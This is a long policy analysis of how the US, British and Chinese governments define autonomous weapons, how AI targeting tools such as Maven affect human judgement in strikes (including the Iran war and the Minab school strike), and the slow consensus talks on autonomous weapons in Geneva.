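In July 2026 these provisions were still a committee draft. To become law, they need approval from the full Senate, agreement with the House on a final text, and the president's signature. They had probably not become law by the end of November. The same draft would have created a command for robotics and autonomous systems, and in its memo of 30 November the Pentagon still allowed for the possibility that Congress would not pass legislation for the Pentagon's own new command.

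## Definitions that decide what a commitment covers

The Pentagon's senior review, conducted by three officials, applies only to autonomous weapons. A military service doesn't need the review for a new drone if it can show that the drone is semi-autonomous in every mode. A government can therefore fully keep its promise about autonomous weapons and give up very little if few of its weapons count as autonomous.

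Governments have never agreed on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, and international forums have no common definition (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The United States, Britain and China have each published their own, and they disagree even about whether weapons that have been in service for decades qualify.

### Three places to draw the line

As the Congressional Research Service points out, the Pentagon classifies weapons as autonomous or semi-autonomous by the operator's role in choosing targets, not by how sophisticated the weapons are. So a Patriot battery in automatic mode is autonomous, though its design is decades old, while a new missile that uses AI to steer itself into a tank is semi-autonomous if a soldier chose the tank. A semi-autonomous weapon may, by itself, find, track and identify possible targets, show them to an operator, rank the ones the operator has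 selected, time the shot and home in. The operator only has to choose the individual targets or "specific target groups".

That last phrase determines how much a machine may do before anyone reviews it. The 2012 directive used it without defining it, which Scharre says caused considerable confusion. The 2023 glossary defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla, and not a general class, such as one model of tank. Scharre calls this the most significant clarification in the revision. In effect it tightened the rule, because a programme manager can no longer argue that all enemy tanks of one model are a group and that a drone hunting for them is therefore semi-autonomous and needs no senior approval.

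The directive also excludes some systems, including cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles and mines. Mines kill without an operator choosing the victim, but other rules govern them.

Britain used to define autonomous systems much more narrowly. Under a definition that the Ministry of Defence adopted in 2011 and kept in its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft (Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2), an autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and able to choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight. Machines that followed fixed rules in response to their sensors counted only as automated, including the Royal Navy's Phalanx guns, which can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves.

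The 2017 doctrine stated that Britain did not intend to develop autonomous weapons. It also stated that no existing machine met its definition, so the commitment restricted none of the machines then in use. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition differed from those of other governments, but the Ministry of Defence declined to change it.

The ministry's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but it does not formally define an autonomous weapon. When another Lords committee asked for a definition in 2023, the government refused, partly because a narrow one could soon be out of date. The old commitment was firm but applied to no existing weapons. The new standard covers many, including Phalanx, but it demands less, since people can be "involved"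 by setting a weapon's limits in advance.

This was probably an improvement at the time. But CSIS describes the autonomy that future drones need as the ability to take a goal and work out how to achieve it, including the route, the target and the method of attack. That is close to what the British doctrine meant by understanding intent. If the ministry had kept its old wording, its promise might have started to restrict real systems just as the technology arrived.

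China's definition is narrower still. In papers for the Geneva talks in 2018 and 2022 it listed five features, and the 2022 paper uses them to mark out "unacceptable" autonomous weapons:

- the weapon is lethal;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

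On the usual reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. Other autonomous weapons can be acceptable if they comply with the law of war and people can suspend them at any time.

No known weapon has all five features. The anti-personnel mine comes closest, because it kills without an operator, cannot be called back and does not distinguish a soldier from a child, but it does not learn. It is hard to see why an army would want a weapon that nobody could stop and that attacked regardless of the target. A ban on this category would add little, because the law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons and a designer could avoid the ban by adding an off switch.

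| | United States, 2023 | Britain, 2017 | China, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot in automatic mode | Autonomous, with supervision | Automated | Not unacceptable: the crew can stop it |
| Harpy | Autonomous in its usual role | Automated | Not unacceptable: it attacks only radars and does not learn |
| Anti-personnel mine | Outside the directive | Automated | Not unacceptable: it does not learn |
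| Missile that homes in on a target a soldier chose | Semi-autonomous | Automated | Not unacceptable: a person chose the target |

### Hard cases for the American line

Of the three definitions, only the American one covers some weapons now in service and excludes others, so it is the one worth testing.

Just Security calls the Harpy, a drone that hunts enemy radars, "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's technical definition. The case has been stronger since 2023, because "enemy radars" is a class of target and not a discrete group. But suppose the operator knows of one particular radar, and no other is within the drone's reach. The directive treats some homing missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the chosen target. By the same logic, a Harpy launched against that one radar could be semi-autonomous, so the same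 drone's category depends on which other radars are in the area.

A weapon can remain semi-autonomous after losing its radio link. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that circles before diving on its target, could pursue a chosen target after the link failed. According to Just Security, operators gave up control only for the final dive. The drone was semi-autonomous because a person had already picked the target. It would be autonomous if it were designed to find another target after losing sight of the first.

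Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, is a similar but harder case. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could then adjust their course without a signal, identify and prioritise targets with onboard cameras, and detonate by themselves. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon rank targets that an operator has selected. The drones fit the semi-autonomous category if each group was a particular set of parked aircraft, but they fit it less well if an operator had in effect told a drone to hit any bomber on the base, even though both instructions might lead to the same strike.

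Operators of Anduril's Altius reportedly approve each target, although the drone could run a whole mission by itself. The exemption from senior review depends on what a weapon is "intended to function" as, so an ability that nobody plans to use may not count. If plans change, the directive requires combatant commanders to get approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions.

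The uncertainty about Russia's V2U is factual. Ukrainian intelligence described it as an autonomous loitering munition after Russia deployed it in February 2025. According to Just Security, it can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control. CSIS calls the V2U fully autonomous, but also says that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest. These statements can be reconciled if CSIS's "true" autonomy includes planning the mission. The American definition does not require mission planning, so the V2U is autonomous under that definition if it can choose a target and attack it after launch.

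A similar dispute surrounds the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that a 2021 UN report linked to attacks on convoys and retreating forces in Libya. Some analysts concluded from the report that the drone had been fully autonomous, because it apparently attacked without a data link to its operator. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says an operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. Nobody can settle the question by inspecting the drone, because the same model could have attacked autonomously or under an operator's control.

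#### The tanks that scatter

Just Security describes the hardest case for the definition. Aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and a brigade launches a swarm of drones against it. The directive gives a particular formation of tanks as an example of a specific target group, so the swarm is semi-autonomous at launch. But the sighting is already 20 minutes old by then, and when the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to find cover. This raises the question of whether the drones may now search for them one by one.

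One answer is that the group consists of those particular tanks, wherever they go, because the commander chose them and scattering does not undo that choice. This works only if the drones can tell those tanks from others, for instance because a surveillance aircraft tracked each one continuously. A drone that can only recognise tanks in general would attack any tank it found, including one that had arrived from elsewhere or was trying to surrender.

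The other answer is that the group is whatever tanks are inside a marked area. This is much easier for software to apply, but it turns the discrete group back into a class of target, limited only by a boundary. The directive rules out a general class but does not specify whether a class limited to an area is acceptable. If it is, almost any autonomous hunt could count as semi-autonomous as long as the marked area was large enough, and the 2023 clarification would have little effect.

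The stricter answer fits the text better, since the glossary's examples all concern particular units. The rule that a weapon must stay within its commander's intended limits, or else stop or ask an operator, also supports this answer. If the commander meant to hit a formation and the formation no longer exists, the swarm should ask. But a commander who expects jamming could state a broader intention before launch. Just Security adds that if the drones then break the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

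The Pentagon could close this gap with one sentence in the glossary, for example one requiring a weapon to track its targets from selection to attack, or return to an operator when it loses them.

### Software that picks targets but fires nothing

The Pentagon's directive does not apply to "systems that are not weapon systems", which seems to exclude a program that ranks targets on a headquarters screen. If the same program runs inside a missile launcher, the directive covers it, because finding possible targets and showing them to operators are among the functions it lists for semi-autonomous weapons. Whether the directive's rules on testing, training and clear displays apply to the program can therefore depend on where it is installed.

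The gap matters because software may largely determine the choice of targets before an operator sees them. Suppose software reduces 5,000 buildings to a list of 50 and an officer approves 40 of them. A person has selected every target, so the weapons that strike them are semi-autonomous. But the software ruled out 4,950 buildings the officer never looked at, and the order in which it listed the other 50 probably affected the officer's choices.

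CSIS proposes treating the whole AI-enabled chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. It would define an autonomous weapon as "any agent" that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone switches it on, whether that agent is inside a munition or is the software commanding one. It argues that this follows from the directive's existing test, which concerns what a system does, because software can choose a target and order an attack just as a drone can. It also cites as support the president's June 2026 memorandum, which requires AI systems themselves to be controllable, not only the munitions they direct.

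The proposal's formal definition covers software that gives the order to fire, though, so it leaves out the program in the example, where an officer still approves each building. CSIS also writes that any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction" would fall within the directive's scope. That looser wording would include the program and could cover nearly every other program that a targeting staff uses.

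CSIS expects autonomy to expand, and it wants the broader definition so that the rules cover the part of the system where the decisions will be made. It is not trying to slow that expansion. It wants the United States to build software that can direct drones from every service, and it warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture".

### The House provision on planning tools

Congress has considered a more direct remedy. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Pentagon one year from enactment to update its policies on the weapons that the directive already covers and on AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. The second category includes tools for planning operations, developing targets, matching weapons to targets and recommending attacks,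 and would clearly cover the program with the list of 50 buildings.

The text dates from May 2026. JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists the section in the version the full committee approved. The committee reported the bill to the House on 15 June, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 8800* (2026). Like the Senate draft, the bill binds nobody until it becomes law.

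In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the measure a "big change." He was concerned that planners now ask AI which targets are worth attacking as well as how to attack them. On a conventional planning staff, many people with different expertise check one another's work. An AI tool may consider the same factors, but the staff can hardly find out how it weighed them.

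The section is weaker than its scope suggests. It would require the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 and to issue or revise other policies "as may be appropriate", so the Pentagon could cover planning tools in a separate, milder document. It would not extend the senior review to those tools. The section does not include the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it uses "human involvement" as only one factor for sorting systems into categories. Requirements for operators to intervene would have to be "realistic and combat-effective", and the Pentagon would decide what that means.

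One item could even loosen the existing rules. The updated policies would need procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities" after material changes to software, models or data. Substantially changed weapons now need another senior review, and the Pentagon could cite this item as a reason to replace that review with a faster process.

The section also covers only systems "intended" for these purposes. If a planner pastes intelligence reports into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for a list of targets, the chatbot has influenced a decision about force, but its developer and the Pentagon may have intended it for office work. The Pentagon would have to base its policy on actual use to cover this case.

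The bill is stronger on reporting. The Pentagon would have to tell the congressional defence committees twice a year, until the end of 2032, which systems and uses it had reviewed and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. This requirement could be the most useful part of the section, because the Pentagon has refused to say whether any weapon has gone through the current review.

The Senate committee's draft has a similar gap on nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate one, but it omits the ban on using AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

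### The case for keeping definitions narrow

A narrow definition is easier to apply than a broad one. An officer can usually say whether an operator chose a target, but would find it much harder to say whether a program "materially influenced" the choice, because almost everything a modern staff does involves software. Weather forecasts and fuel calculations influence which targets a commander attacks. If senior officials had to approve every such tool, they would probably stop reading the files. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports oversight of planning tools but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the difficulty would be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the AI improves.

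Narrow definitions are also easier to agree on. States are more willing to renounce a weapon none of them owns, and a modest ban might be a first step towards a broader one. Familiar wording helps too. For example, a 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress copied the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system nearly word for word.

Governments would find the Chinese list easy to accept because it would change nothing, which weakens the argument from agreement. A treaty based on the list might also do harm, since governments could claim that the world had judged every weapon outside it acceptable.

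The argument that narrow definitions are easier to apply is better, but it supports precise definitions, which don't have to be narrow. The old British definition was extremely narrow and almost impossible to apply, because nobody had a test for whether a machine understood a commander's intent. The American definition covers many more weapons and is much easier to use. Its worst problem, the scattered tanks, comes from a vague term that the Pentagon could define more precisely without making the category smaller.

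A broad definition can also allow different requirements for the systems it covers. The House text would have the Pentagon sort systems by mission, autonomy, human involvement and consequences, and set requirements for each category. A fuel calculator might need a short form, while a program that recommends targets might need full testing in realistic conditions. But the Pentagon could put an inconvenient program in the lowest category, where it would escape scrutiny as effectively as it would under a narrow definition. The twice-yearly reports might not expose this, because they would not have to list systems that the Pentagon hadn't reviewed.

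## How much human judgment remains in practice

A decline in how much judgment people exercise is harder to document than a change in a policy's wording, because armies rarely publish how long anyone spent on a decision. Software finds targets faster than before, so officers have more to approve, and staff cuts leave fewer people to check the work.

"Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote on 11 March 2026, in the second week of the American and Israeli war on Iran. He added that AI tools can reduce work that used to take hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study of military AI, opens with both statements. Both can be true, because a person can make the final decision after hours of review or after a quick look.

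### Seconds per target

American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If a single approval chain (the officers who handle a strike request until one of them authorises it) had handled the first 1,000 targets, it would have had about 86 seconds for each. Ten chains working in parallel would have had 14.4 minutes per target.

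These averages are rough, and the number of chains isn't public. Planners choose fixed targets such as bases and radars long before a war, so officers had probably approved much of the first day's list in advance, with far more than 86 seconds for each target. Analysts, lawyers and weapons specialists also work on a target before an officer approves it, and the averages don't include their time. But the averages could also overstate the time officers had, because they count only the targets that American forces hit. If officers rejected one candidate for every one they approved, they had half as long for each.

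Later figures from the same war partly avoid the problem, because fewer of the targets are likely to have come from a pre-war list. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre behind *Beyond Targeting*, cites a briefing by Cooper that put the count at 5,500 by 11 March. That is roughly 580 targets a day since 5 March, which would leave two and a half minutes per target if one chain handled them all, or 25 minutes if ten chains shared them. This slower pace may be the better guide to what officers faced during the fighting.

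Much of the speed comes from the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies. It began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can now use it with Anthropic's Claude to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations. Every American regional command uses Maven, and a memo reported in Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) gives it stable long-term funding.

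The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. "Process" may only mean finding and listing a target. But if people had to approve everything on such a list, the time for each would shrink quickly:

| Workload | One chain | Ten chains |
|---|---|---|
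| Iran, 5 to 11 March: about 580 targets a day | 2.5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Iran, first day: 1,000 targets | 86 seconds | 14.4 minutes |
| Maven with language models: 5,000 targets a day | 17 seconds | 2.9 minutes |

To spend ten minutes on each of 5,000 targets in one day, an army would need about 35 officers approving strikes at all times. It could find that many, but the software is partly meant to reduce the number of people needed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that took about 2,000 in 2003. Probasco's earlier 2024 study of the corps described its goal as making 1,000 good decisions an hour on whether to accept or dismiss a target. If 20 people split those decisions equally, they would have 72 seconds for each one.

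The smaller team presumably exercises more than a hundredth of the judgment that the 2,000 did, since many of them probably spent their days copying coordinates from one system to another. Losing that work does no harm, but the larger staff also included more people who might notice an error. Manson told GZERO Media that commanders' ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the Iran campaign as new in its scale and pace, since several armies had already used AI for targeting for years.

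### What a short check can catch

The best-known report of very short human checks concerns Lavender, an Israeli program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham published it in April 2024 in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Officers reportedly took about 20 seconds to approve each of Lavender's recommendations. The program reportedly listed up to 37,000 people and had an error rate of about 10 per cent. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, recounts these claims and the dispute over them.

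The Israel Defense Forces acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its systems help human analysts rather than replace them, and called the reported figures "baseless in fact". No independent inquiry has resolved the dispute.

If the officers' account is right, one person could have checked all 37,000 names, at 20 seconds each, in about 26 eight-hour shifts. According to +972, the officers mostly used those 20 seconds to confirm that the target was a man. That would catch cases where the software had mistaken a woman for a militant, but not cases where it had wrongly marked a man as a militant, which is the error a person most needs to catch.

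The Cove argues that an army needs a written procedure for such approvals whether its officers took 20 seconds or 200. That is true, but the time also matters, because in 200 seconds an officer can at least open the file and see the basis for the recommendation.

Its own example is more favourable to short checks. At 2.47 a.m., an Australian commander receives an ally's AI-generated recommendation to strike, with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal adviser has 30 of them. The ally's analysts have spent sixteen hours studying the target. Ninety seconds may be enough to ask whether anything has changed since they finished, but not to redo their work. The commander has met none of the analysts and can't fully audit the model. A short approval can therefore reflect real judgment if other people exercised most of it earlier, but it reflects almost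 none if they also assumed that the next person would check.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who helped explain the 2023 directive, and the analyst Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants first identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then saw a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system that the researchers described as either thoroughly or less thoroughly tested. Participants could then change their answers, and the researchers used these changes to measure how far they relied on the advice.

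People's reliance on the algorithm depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to it. People with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on participants' trust in AI, the difficulty of the task and how the adviser's competence was described.

The participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with no lives at stake, so we can infer little about officers from the size of the effect. Training might make an officer more careful, but a survey leaves out fatigue, a queue of waiting targets and a superior who wants an answer. The way trust varies with knowledge may apply to officers better than the size of the effect does. If so, a short introductory course could bring officers to roughly the level of knowledge at which people trust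 the machine too much.

Experiments with other professionals suggest that expertise is only partial protection. In a flight simulator study that Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, airline pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although other instruments showed it was running normally. A 2012 review of medical research by Kate Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. A doctor who would have got 20 cases in 100 wrong unaided would get about 25 wrong after bad advice. Pilots and doctors do different work from targeting officers, but they are also trained and answer for deadly mistakes.

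Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, an American information operations officer, warns that reviewers may increasingly validate a model's logic and stop challenging it independently. Witnesses similarly told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to secure control if the software shortens the time anyone has to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

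### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Other counts put the number killed at 165 or 175. The school stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.

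The site had been separate from the base for about a decade. The Washington Post (2026) examined satellite images with outside experts and found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016. Google Earth images show an outdoor play area as early as 2017.

The Associated Press (2026) states as fact that at least one American missile struck the school. By early July the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame. According to Airwars, it had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base.

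The rest comes from officials who mostly spoke anonymously. Two told The Intercept (*Pentagon Report*, 2026) that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike, although the president had disputed this. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that the weapon was a Tomahawk missile and that outdated data had reached Central Command, though investigators did not yet fully understand how. In July three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings included alerts built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

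Whether AI contributed to the mistake is unknown. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that investigators had looked into whether AI models or other data-processing programs caused it, but nobody has published an answer. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials also blame over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026).

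The Pentagon gave the inquiry into the Iran school strike to a general from outside Central Command. Members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent say that the general submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

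The evidence from Minab fits poorly with the common claim that machines chose targets there too fast for anyone to check. American forces hit the school on the first morning, so the site was probably on a list from before the war. If so, the 86 seconds are irrelevant, because somebody had years to look at a current satellite image, which takes a few minutes. And if CNN's sources are right, software produced a warning and people overrode it.

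That is still a failure of human judgment, perhaps a more worrying one. Everyone could have followed the approval procedure, with an authorised officer making the final decision, and the decision would still have relied on information about the place that was about ten years old. A faster campaign makes this error more likely even when officers approve targets in advance, because planners need a longer list and have to keep each entry up to date. The unpublished report may well show when an officer last reviewed the target, who saw the alerts, and what they had to do to dismiss them, which would be enough to choose between these explanations.

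### A doctrine that lets software start

When people exercise less judgment in practice, the written procedures can eventually change too. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, which guides how all the services choose and attack targets. The Pentagon did not publish the text, but *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises a report by Bloomberg, which saw internal documents. Under existing procedures a human operator initiates each action, but the new doctrine describes possible systems in which AI initiates some steps while a person supervises.

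For those steps, this moves the person from in the loop to on the loop. Suppose a satellite detects a missile launcher at night. Until now, an analyst would notice it, ask for a drone to take a closer look, and pass the result to a planner, who would propose a weapon. In the system described in the doctrine, software might send the drone, match a weapon to the launcher and show an officer the finished proposal. The officer would still decide whether to fire, but staff would no longer make the three or four earlier decisions, each of which gave them a chance to say that something looked odd.

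Officials deny that this takes the decision away from people. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Bloomberg that the revision took several years and drew on lessons from military operations. A defence official said that the Pentagon's AI tools do not autonomously select and strike targets, and that military leaders keep control of every engagement. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a Congressional Research Service report on the size of the American forces, finds the same assurance in the Pentagon's strategy documents.

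The two accounts are compatible. The official described the tools the Pentagon uses now, while the doctrine also covers future ones. A future tool that found the launcher, sent the drone and chose the weapon would still fit the official's description if a person pressed the last button. "Humans decide" is a weaker assurance than it sounds, because it would remain true even if software took over every step but the last.

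The revision may have tightened other rules. The Air Force's updated targeting doctrine, released on 1 May, incorporates changes from the joint publication, including 50 revised definitions. It also adds requirements for reducing and responding to civilian harm, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026). The newsletter's short summary does not mention AI initiating anything, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Bloomberg.

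Developers are already building for this way of working. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool made of software agents, programs that carry out several steps on their own. Some commanders want to move carefully. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, told a conference that people must be confident AI will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered" (Association of Defense Communities, *Push For AI in Battle Met with Calls for Caution*, 2026).

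### Fewer people behind the operator

Operators depend on people they never see to test the software and write the guidance for using it. In 2022 the Pentagon assigned one of its offices to oversee responsible use of AI. By February 2026 that office had filled three of the ten posts authorised for the work. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports this among the findings that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, published on 14 October. Of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's Responsible AI strategy, 29 remained incomplete in April. The working council meant to coordinate them did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

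Officials told the GAO that the staff had been busy with related work, including guidance on generative AI and contributions to government-wide advice on AI risk. That explanation is reasonable, but it also shows that three people could not keep up with the work of ten. The staff shortage affects the autonomous weapons directive too, because the senior review's check against the Responsible AI strategy is weaker if nearly half of the strategy's tasks are unfinished.

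The office's parent organisation has also moved down the hierarchy. The Pentagon's chief AI officer used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense, but in August 2025 the deputy secretary had the officer report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead. The change was meant to drive the adoption of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

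The directive leaves much of the retesting of changed software to the Pentagon's independent testing office. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office cut from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. This weakened the safeguard without any change to the directive, because a smaller office can order fewer tests and read fewer results.

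These cuts were part of a much larger reduction. The Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, roughly a tenth of its civilian workforce, and had no plan to review the effects, according to GAO findings reported in Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. Nobody has shown that the missing staff caused a particular bad strike. The figure of three remaining posts out of ten measures capacity, not the quality of those three people's work.

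### Where the saved time goes

Supporters of military AI argue that it can let people exercise more judgment by doing the searching and sorting for them. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that the command often left a lot of information unused because it lacked analysts. A staff without AI will miss a photograph of children in a yard too if nobody opens it. Jesse Crifasi, a former Army targeting officer, wants AI used where it adds the most value and people at the key decision points.

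Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that software could do two tasks that are mostly drudgery faster and with fewer people, while keeping human judgment. The tasks are resupplying artillery units with ammunition and planning the daily schedule of air sorties, which now takes 72 hours. Much of the data for such work sits in slides and in spreadsheets that only one unit uses. Their argument is convincing for ammunition, where a mistake usually means a late delivery. In targeting, drudgery is harder to separate from judgment, because an analyst doing the dull work of comparing two images may be the one who notices a school.

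People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have changed the outcome by flagging contradictions between the reports, but opposes letting it make the decision in ground combat. Using AI this way would work against automation bias, because the software would give the officer reasons to doubt.

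The disagreement is over how an army uses the time that software saves. In an invented example, a staff reviews 1,000 targets a day, of which 1 per cent are wrong, and catches 80 per cent of the errors, so two wrong targets get through. Software then halves the error rate but raises the number of targets to 5,000, and the hurried reviewers catch only 20 per cent of the errors. Of the 25 wrong targets, 20 get through, ten times as many as before, even though the software is more accurate than the old method. If the reviewers had still caught 80 per cent, five would have got through, a lower rate per strike than before. The example shows how both sides can be right about the same software.

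In Iran, the United States seems to have used at least part of the gain to strike more. Cooper described the opening assault as nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003. Striking more may have been the right military choice, and it does not prove that officers checked each target less. Human Rights Watch (2026) fears that protection for civilians will gradually weaken as armies come to accept limited human judgment, and wants states to explain in their doctrine how they will prevent this.

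The Cove suggests that an operator read out the model's name, its confidence score and the source of its data, and that the commander acknowledge each before approving a strike. A second officer would have to agree when the risk to civilians passed a set threshold. These steps take time, which an army under missile attack may not have, but most targets in a planned campaign are not firing when the strike is being approved.

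Armies could measure how much judgment officers exercise by recording how long they spend on each recommendation and how many they reject. A falling rejection rate could mean that the software has improved or that officers are checking less carefully. To tell which, a commander could insert known errors into the queue during exercises and count how many the officers catch. Airports test their X-ray screeners in a similar way, by showing them images of fake weapons.

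## Thirteen years of consensus talks in Geneva

Any one of the 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can block a text on autonomous weapons, whereas the Pentagon can change its directive with one signature. Governments therefore give up wording until nobody objects, which can weaken a commitment before anyone has made it. The members first agreed to discuss these weapons in November 2013, and in November 2026 they agreed to continue the talks until 2028.

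### How the CCW works

The CCW dates from 1980. The main treaty contains general rules, and separate protocols limit particular weapons. There are five protocols so far, on subjects such as blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The members adopted the latest in 2003, and a rule on autonomous weapons would probably become the sixth. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and his newsletter gives the most detailed public account of the talks.

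CCW states decide by consensus, which means that a text passes if no state objects. Many other international bodies can vote when consensus fails, but the CCW cannot. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports an argument by Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office that consensus there has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement". States can also block procedural decisions. On 12 and 13 November 2026, two annual CCW meetings on mines and explosive remnants ended without an agenda, because Russia would not accept one unless the others restricted when observers such as the European Union could speak.

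A delegation that can veto the whole text can in effect veto any word in it, by withholding consent until that word is removed. If talks collapse, a government that wants no treaty gets what it wanted, while one that wants a treaty loses years of work. The government that wants a treaty therefore tends to give way, usually late at night on the last day.

A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so opponents could also let one pass and not join it. They probably use the veto anyway because a protocol would give allies, courts and arms buyers a standard for judging every state's weapons.

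### The words for human control

| Date | Text | Words on the human role | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Mandate for informal talks | None | No duty |
| 2019 | Guiding principles | "Human responsibility" | People stay responsible; control not required |
| November 2024 | Rolling text | "context-appropriate human control and judgement" | Wider: a duty and a ban |
| December 2025 | Rolling text | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Narrower: no ban |
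| July 2026 | Draft report | "human judgement and control" | Mixed |
| September 2026 | Adopted report | "control and human judgment" | Narrower: "human" covers only judgment |

The 2013 mandate asked experts to discuss "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". This phrase let governments talk without agreeing on whether such weapons existed, and is still in the title of the talks. In 2016 the members replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) open to every member, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

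In 2019 the members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. The central one was that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". Retaining responsibility requires less than retaining control, since an officer can be held responsible for a strike that nobody could have stopped. Another principle let the quality and extent of "human-machine interaction" depend on the operational context and the weapon's characteristics, much as the United States does with "appropriate levels of human judgment".

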